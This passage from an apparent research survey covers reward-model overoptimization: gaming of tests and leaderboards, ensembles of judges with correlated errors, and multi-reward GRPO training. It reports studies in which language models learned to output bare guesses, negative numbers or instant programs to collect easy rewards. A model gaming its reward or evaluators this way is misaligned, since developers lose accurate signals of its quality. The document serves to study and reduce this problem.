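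Te Nijenhuis and colleagues also studied gains from training on the single items of Raven's matrices, a visual pattern-completion test. The method is especially unreliable for single items. In *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, Wicherts (2017) used it to compare one group's answers to 60 Raven's items with another group's answers to 60 items about personality or about anxiety and anger. It still indicated that the groups differed in *g*. Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek replied in *Analysing group differences in intelligence using the psychometric meta-analytic method* that Wicherts had ignored a version of the method that includes meta-analytic corrections. Wicherts answered that such corrections can't repair the method. This dispute concerns single items, so it doesn't undermine the 64 studies of whole tests.

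A study of schooling found a similar result with a different method. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten cognitive tests at age 70. More education was associated with higher scores on particular skills, and *g* did not account for the link. But *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that this is unsurprising if *g* emerges the way mutualism proposes, because education could then work only through narrower abilities.

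A gain outside the general factor isn't necessarily gaming either. Someone who learns French has acquired a real skill, even if it doesn't help with geometry. The loadings help predict whether a gain will carry over to other tests, but people have to look at what the test-taker learned to decide whether it was worth learning.

### Test sets and leaderboards

Image classification is the most encouraging case. For years, researchers compared their programs on the same ImageNet images, and many feared the programs had become good only at those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and programs that had improved more on the old images also improved more on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute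 the fall to the new images being slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting in more than a hundred public machine-learning competitions.

Gaming a large test set by trial and error is slow. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 classifiers that are all 75% accurate and reports the best result on 50,000 images. Luck would raise the reported accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points, while real improvements over the years have added more than 20.

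Gaming every metric is easier with language models, because their training data may contain the test questions from every public benchmark. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that training on Arena data greatly improved results on similar questions. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

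The difference from ImageNet is partly scale, because 20 points can move a model several places on a leaderboard where the top models are close together. The same 20 points matter much less in a comparison between a new model and one from two years earlier.

### Hidden and randomly chosen metrics

Evaluators can also hide which metrics will count. Suppose the school in the invented example announces that only one of four tests, drawn at random after pupils have prepared, will determine the grade. Two hours of cramming for one test then gives a one-in-four chance of an extra point, or 8 hours per expected point, compared with 6 for learning. This deters cramming as much as averaging all four tests would, but the school has to grade only one. Developers can likewise hide a random part of a rubric during training.

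Pupils who only need to pass may respond differently. A pupil who needs only one more point and accepts an even chance of getting it can cram for two of the four tests in 4 hours. Learning takes less time than cramming only for pupils who want more than a 75% chance. The leaked answer key still works for everyone, because it raises whichever score the school draws.

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) discusses secret metrics, random weights and metrics chosen after the fact. These make gaming harder, but people may see them as unfair, and they give whoever chooses the metrics a chance to favor someone. They also make feedback less useful, as the unpredictable weights in CMS's hospital ratings did. Secrecy works only if people understand the broader goal, just as pupils can't prepare for an exam without knowing its subject.

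Secret metrics also leak. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can infer a rule from the decisions it produces, and that insiders who know the rule have an advantage over outsiders. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as schools do when they write new exam questions every year. New questions make an old answer key useless, but they don't help if the new key leaks too.

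Manheim also suggests announcing all the metrics in advance and reserving the right to discard some after seeing the results. People then know what to work on, but they risk wasting their effort if they game a metric too obviously. An independent person should decide which metrics to discard under a published procedure, because otherwise evaluators could discard whichever metrics favored the people they disliked.

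## Do ensembles of reward models resist overoptimization?

Ensembles resist overoptimization better than single reward models do, but they don't protect against errors that all their members share. An ensemble is a group of reward models or judges that score the same answers, and developers combine the scores, usually by averaging. All the members are supposed to measure the same quality, unlike separate rewards such as those for accuracy and politeness.

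### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Suppose *J* judges score an answer, and each judge's error averages zero and has a variance of *σ*². Let *ρ* be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The error of the average score is the sum of the *J* errors divided by *J*. The variance of that sum consists of *J* variances of *σ*² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances that average *ρσ*². Dividing by *J*² gives

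variance of the average's error = *σ*²(1/*J* + ((*J* − 1)/*J*)*ρ*)

Adding judges shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second grows toward *ρ*. The effective panel size is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance, which is *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the results are:

| Judges | Share of variance left | Effective panel size |
|---|---|---|
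| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.98 |

However many judges the developer adds, the panel never reduces variance more than 1/*ρ* independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two judges, and going from five judges to a hundred removes less than a tenth of a single judge's variance. Lowering the correlation helps far more. With a correlation of 0.1, five judges leave 0.28 of that variance, which is less than a panel of any size leaves at 0.5.

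### What disagreement can't reveal

Developers might hope to catch errors by distrusting answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this misses the most dangerous ones. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / *J*

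expected disagreement = own variance × (*J* − 1)/*J*

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each judge's score and the mean score. Shared variance doesn't appear in the second formula because an error that raises every score equally doesn't change those distances.

A panel whose judges disagree more can have a more accurate average. In one hypothetical panel of five judges, shared errors have a variance of 0.9 and each judge's own errors have a variance of 0.1. Disagreement is only 0.08, but the average's error has a variance of 0.92. In a second panel of five, the shared variance is 0.1 and the individual variance is 0.9. Disagreement is nine times as high, at 0.72, but the variance of the average's error is only 0.28.

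The judges' scores alone cannot separate shared error from quality. If every judge gives an extra point to answers with bulleted lists, the lists may make answers a point better, or they may be worthless and the judges overrate them by a point. The scores are the same either way. In general, adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Estimating shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel or assumptions about how the errors behave.

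### Choosing the best of *K* answers

Selection makes the remaining error matter more, because the highest average score tends to go to an answer that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this effect when a developer picks the best of *K* answers. If the average's error is normal with variance *v*, the chance that it exceeds *t* is at most e^(−*t*²/2*v*). Among *K* answers, the expected number of errors above *t* is at most *K* times that, which equals 1 when

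*t* = √(2*v* log *K*)

The proof shows that the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most this much on average, not counting any error that is the same for all answers to the question, which can't affect the choice. The chosen answer is worse than the best available one by at most twice as much.

With *σ* = 1, the limit is 2.35 for a single judge choosing among 16 answers, 1.82 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.05 for five independent judges. For a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.5 choosing among 256 answers, the limit is 2.37, so choosing among more answers cancels the benefit of adding 99 judges.

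Actual losses can be much smaller. In simulations with normal errors, overrating reached at most 56% of its limit and the loss of quality at most 12%. The bound also assumes light tails, so it doesn't hold for the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning in general either, because training can move a model toward answers that the judges rate much less reliably.

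### Using two outside anchors

An anchor is an estimate of quality from outside the panel, such as a check against known answers or an outside judge's score. A single noisy anchor makes shared error look larger than it is, because when a developer subtracts the anchor from each judge's score, the anchor's own error enters every difference and looks exactly like an error the judges share. If the panel's average has an error variance of 0.6 and the anchor has an error variance of 0.4, the developer will estimate the error variance of the panel's average as 1.0.

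Afrin and Shihab fix this by adding a second anchor. If the panel's average has error *e* and the anchors have errors *a*₁ and *a*₂, subtracting each anchor's score from the panel's gives *e* − *a*₁ and *e* − *a*₂. Their product is *e*² − *ea*₁ − *ea*₂ + *a*₁*a*₂. If all three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last three terms average zero over many answers, which leaves the average of *e*², the correct variance of 0.6.

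The method worked almost perfectly in simulations, but good anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where one judge tended to rank highly the answers that the other ranked low. Developers most need anchors for open-ended questions, because nobody can look up the right answer.

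Even with a reliable anchor, a guarantee requires a lot of data. On mathematics questions, Afrin and Shihab estimated a typical error variance of 0.017 from 80 pairs of answers, but had to add a safety margin of about 0.61, which left the guarantee valid but useless. They calculated that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

They also tested whether panels choose better answers in practice. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics questions, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 questions, compared with 9 for the best single reward model. None of the other rules they tried, such as ranking answers by their lowest score or penalizing disagreement, reliably beat the average.

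The panel of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its choices less. But the language model got only 3% of its answers right, so results with a stronger language model could differ.

Another of their tests used a panel of four reward models from three families, with an effective size of only about 1.5. Compared with one reward model, the panel reduced overrating by 33% to 46% but the loss of quality by only 10% to 16%. A single held-out judge measured quality, so some of the apparent shared error may have been the judge's own.

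### How the gold score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of overoptimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold evaluator's score.

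The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *α* is how fast the score rises at first, and *β* is how strongly further optimization counteracts the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

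With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting level at *d* = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach that distance more easily because it changes the model itself. The gold score then follows a slightly different curve, and the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

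Larger reward models and more training data both raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The fall in the gold score also means that the small reward models' errors weren't simply normal and independent of quality.

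Methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

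√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Optimizing much beyond log *M* therefore risks overoptimization without offering much further gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. More data is thus an expensive way to make hard optimization safe, and an ensemble is attractive partly because it can reuse the data a developer already has.

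### Mean, worst case and uncertainty penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. In some experiments they also flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

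They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (the worst case), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to three invented answers:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
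| Bad answer that all models overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Taking the mean ranks the bad answer, which one model overrates, above the good answer. The two more cautious rules avoid this mistake, but all three rules fail when every model overrates the same answer.

Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. Averaging the scores led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but still beat single reward models.

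Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit, and ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the language model.

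### Changing the seed before pretraining

The members of those ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined whether this makes their errors too similar. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and summarizing news articles without making false claims.

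The 25 reward models for a task performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run also scored each other's choices too highly.

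Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five, using a larger reward model as the evaluator. When they selected the best Reddit summaries with the largest members, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting model this often:

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Different pretraining seeds | 90% |

They also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths. With single reward models, the evaluator's score often fell when a weak penalty let the language model move far from its starting point. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, this happened only with the smallest members. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on that data, showed more overoptimization.

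Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at the answers themselves and found five changes that no ensemble prevented. The share of helpful replies containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. News summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which makes false claims less likely but the summaries less informative.

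All the members rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. Optimization can move a model toward answers far from that boundary, where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. A small preference in the data can then have a large effect. People had preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, but their ratings gave no evidence that summaries should be twice as long.

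### Do the two studies conflict?

Coste and colleagues write that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, at least when selecting the best of *n* answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues call their own conclusions "more negative". Coste and colleagues' better result can't be explained by more diverse ensembles, because they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produces the less effective kind of ensemble.

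One explanation is that the two groups measured success differently. Coste and colleagues counted an ensemble as successful if the gold score didn't fall. Eisenstein and colleagues also counted lists and measured length, which can change while a score is still rising. If the gold model in the first study gave higher scores to answers with lists, as the small reward models did, extra lists would have counted as an improvement. Checking that study's answers for lists and unusual length would show whether this happened.

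The training labels also differed. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of answer, so the mistakes they cause probably vary more from one reward model to another, and ensembles help most when mistakes vary. Human preferences can systematically favor a feature such as length, and every reward model can learn and exaggerate that bias.

Both groups found that ensembles beat single reward models and that reinforcement learning against an ensemble can still overoptimize. They differ on the best way to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually at or near the top and that taking the lowest score did worse, whereas in the best-of-*n* experiments of Coste and colleagues, the mean was the only rule that overoptimized. Coste and colleagues' smaller reward models and noisier labels may explain this, since Eisenstein and colleagues also found a slight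 advantage for cautious rules among their smallest reward models for Reddit summaries.

### Cheaper ensembles and larger ones

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) propose averaging the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behavior, instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member of the ensemble.

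*WARM* explains that weight averaging works because reward models that start from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for their averaged weights to form a working model. The method therefore depends on shared pretraining and can't use the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes another approach with the same limitation, in which one shared model has several output layers that each give a score.

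Adding members has a limit too. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study reward models trained independently by the same process. As the ensemble grows, the results of optimizing its mean reward approach those of optimizing the average reward over infinitely many training runs. With *n* models, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the gap. The results approach those of optimizing the true reward if the process is unbiased, but if every run tends to overrate lists, adding models doesn't remove that bias.

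The theorem doesn't establish how large an ensemble needs to be. Its bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. For rewards of up to 5 points and a penalty of 1, this factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which could make the bound uninformative for any ensemble of practical size.

### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Using judges from different companies seems to help less than the benefit of different pretraining seeds would suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven companies decided how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation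 could never raise that above 2.6.

Pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, barely more than the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. The effective size was still only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous questions don't explain the result. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three such datasets.

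When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%, though a developer needs known answers to identify the best member.

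Studies of other tasks found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

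*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation may be harmless, because even two perfectly calibrated forecasters would miss chance events in the same way.

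The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. Outsiders can't always tell why. In the first study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

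Correlations between pairs of judges also don't determine how often the whole panel is wrong together. Consider three judges who are each wrong half the time, with uncorrelated errors. If the number of wrong judges is always one or three, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. If the number is always zero or two, they are never all wrong together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found large differences of this kind in practice. In one comparison, all 17 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model with a single common factor predicted. On a test of graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Developers who want to know how often all their judges fail together therefore have to measure it directly.

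Lowering the correlation helps less if it means using less accurate judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two reward models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong at once from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the models in the more diverse pair each have an error rate of 23%, that probability is 9.9% and the benefit disappears.

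Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

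Gorbett and colleagues also developed a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of the claims is true, so if both models accept both, they must share an error. This logical constraint is outside information that scores alone don't contain.

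After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It also works only on claims with a clear logical opposite, so it is more useful for checking facts than for judging whether an essay is well written.

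## How does the way rewards are combined change what is learned?

The rule for combining rewards sets how much of one quality a model can give up to gain another. If the rule treats all rewards alike, training tends to favor whichever is easiest to earn, even when every reward measures something worth having. Averaging several judges' scores for the same quality reduces the effect of their separate errors, but adding a correctness score to a brevity score sets how much extra brevity makes up for a loss of correctness.

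### Reward models with several scores

A multi-objective reward model gives each answer several scores instead of one. To train such models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 people rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table shows how strongly four of them correlated with the fifth, helpfulness, in this dataset and in its predecessor:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
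|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence probably became less predictive because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. The 0.94 for correctness is suspiciously high. Two annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both attributes. If we treat that as a correlation, an average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92, and two such averages with independent errors could correlate at about 0.92 at most. Some of the annotators' errors therefore probably carried over from one attribute to the other, which is the halo effect again.

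In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores 19 attributes. A small network sets each attribute's weight based on the question, so safety can count for a lot when a question invites a harmful answer and for little when it is about algebra. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on.

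Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so almost any weights would have favored long answers. The developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. If a standardized score correlates with verbosity at 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times the standardized verbosity score brings the correlation to zero. As with the length penalty Lamparth and colleagues tested, this correction may stop working once a model trains on the corrected score. It also removes any credit longer answers received for being more complete.

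Developers now often combine learned scores like these with rewards for things a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right, follows the required format or stays under a length limit.

### The point where each reward stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied overoptimization with two rewards at once. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic metrics as a proxy for quality.

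Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The value of the reward at the turning point is called its proxy point. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two separate proxy points.

Correlation can cause this because two correlated rewards may partly pay for the same thing. Suppose training raises one reward by *a* and the other by *b*, and

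quality = 4*a* + 4*b* − *a*² − *b*² − *ab*

The last term accounts for both rewards encouraging the same thing, for example stock phrases, so that raising both produces too much of it. If training raises only the first reward, quality peaks at 4, when *a* = 2. Raising both to 2 also gives a quality of 4, so raising the second reward adds nothing. Quality is highest when both are 1.33, which gives 5.33. Without the last term, raising both to 2 would be best.

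Moskovitz and colleagues didn't vary the correlation between rewards. Their only evidence that it matters is that the joint peak differs from the separate ones, which could also happen with uncorrelated rewards if quality depends on how they combine.

Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to hit its proxy point. The weight on a reward rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above, and the weight can fall below zero. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and so did the separate proxy points. The method therefore needs fairly precise targets, and finding them requires some independent measure of quality. Finding the targets first took about ten training runs, but a later version searched for them during a single run. In 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported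 Regularization* applied the idea to one learned reward model, using the most cautious proxy point from several runs.

### Why training drifts toward the easy reward

Many developers now train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

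Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze GRPO with a hard primary reward, such as correctness, and an easy auxiliary one, such as brevity. The model in their analysis can give three kinds of answer. A useless answer earns nothing. An easy answer always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability *η*, the compatibility of the two rewards. A hard answer earns both with the same probability *η*. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability *ρ*, the primary success rate, and nothing if it fails. With *η* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.9, the probabilities are:

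| Rewards earned | Easy answer | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Primary only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

If the developer adds the two rewards, an easy answer earns 1.10 on average and a hard one 1.01. But if the developer cares about the primary reward nine times as much as the auxiliary one, so that the true reward is 0.9 × primary + 0.1 × auxiliary, easy answers earn an average true reward of 0.19 and hard ones 0.83.

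Li and colleagues prove that training leads the model to give only easy answers under any rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one success above none, and never scores two below one. The proof pairs the outcomes of easy and hard answers. In a share *η* of cases, both answers earn both rewards and tie. In the rest, the easy answer always earns one reward, while the hard answer earns one with probability *ρ* and otherwise none. Since the rule scores either reward the same, the easy answer never does worse, and it does better in a share (1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*) of cases, which is 9% here. An answer's advantage rises with its own reward, so easy answers have the higher average advantage whatever mix of answers the model currently gives.

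Hard answers can still become more common at first, because each kind of answer is reinforced in proportion to how often the model gives it. Suppose the model starts with 50% useless, 5% easy and 45% hard answers. Easy and hard answers both beat useless ones, but hard answers come up nine times as often as easy ones, so they spread first and the true reward rises. Eventually only easy and hard answers remain. Advantages average zero within a group, so the easy answers must then have a positive average advantage and the hard ones a negative one. With groups of eight, easy answers rise to 99% of the total after about 10,000 updates.

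For simple addition, this result is unsurprising, since 1.10 is more than 1.01. By the theorem, every other formula of this kind also drifts, even from a good starting point. Whether the drift does harm depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values brevity as much as correctness should be happy with the easy answers. The drift can also be very slow when *η* or *ρ* is close to 1, so a short training run may end before the drift does damage.

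The theorem doesn't cover rules that give no credit for auxiliary success alone. One example is to pay the lower of the two rewards. Both kinds of answer then earn 0.10 on average, so training has no reason to favor easy answers, but no reason to favor hard ones either. Another is gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only if the answer also earns the primary one:

gated reward = primary × (1 + *λ* × auxiliary) / (1 + *λ*)

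With *λ* = 1, an answer that earns both rewards gets 1, one that earns only the primary reward gets 0.5, and all others get 0. Hard answers now earn 0.505 on average and easy ones 0.10. Li and colleagues prove that, for any positive *λ*, training then converges to hard answers from any starting point, as long as hard answers sometimes succeed and the two rewards don't always occur together.

### Short guesses and instant programs

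Li and colleagues also trained real language models on difficult mathematics problems. In one experiment, the auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens (word fragments), which many correct solutions exceed. In another, it went to negative final answers, a deliberate flaw, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

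| Rule | Pass@4, brevity reward | Average tokens | Correct and short | Pass@4, negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Each reward normalized | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 | 0.021 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 | 0.040 |
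| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every rule except gating produced a model that wrote a guess without any reasoning. These models did far worse than a model trained on correctness alone, but better than the untrained model. This was probably because the untrained model often reached the 512-token limit before finishing. Gating lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points and shortened answers by 44%.

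The lower-of-two rule shows that a rule can also fail in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Under this rule, a long correct answer gets no reward, and the untrained model gave short correct answers only 0.3% of the time. Guessing was probably the easiest way to get any reward. Gating gave half the reward for a long correct answer, which encouraged the model to learn to solve the problems first.

A small auxiliary weight fails partly because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one of them is short. With a weight of 0.1, the short answer earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as with a weight of 0.9. On problems that the model rarely solves, the size of the weight therefore makes no difference. In the experiment with negative answers, a weight of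 0.1 was safe for Qwen3-4B but led the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to answer nearly every problem with a negative number.

The constraint was a loose adaptation of the method from Moskovitz and colleagues. It required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward and set no upper limit. Once the model exceeded that share, the auxiliary weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model didn't recover. The original method would have used a negative weight to counter the excess, so this result provides little evidence of how well that method would have worked.

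Programming tasks gave similar results. Li and colleagues rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which is too fast for any correct program. Adding this reward to the one for correctness lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.108, compared with 0.585 for gating. Gating helped less in some other cases. With a brevity reward, two Llama models trained with gating got 66% and 63% of answers right, while some ungated rules kept accuracy between 55% and 62%. Training on correctness alone gave 77%.

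### Normalized and adaptive weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when developers add rewards together before normalizing them. Suppose the model writes two answers and one of them earns nothing. Whether the other earns one reward or two, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for two. It improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6.3% over GRPO while keeping more answers short. Developers have since used it elsewhere, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

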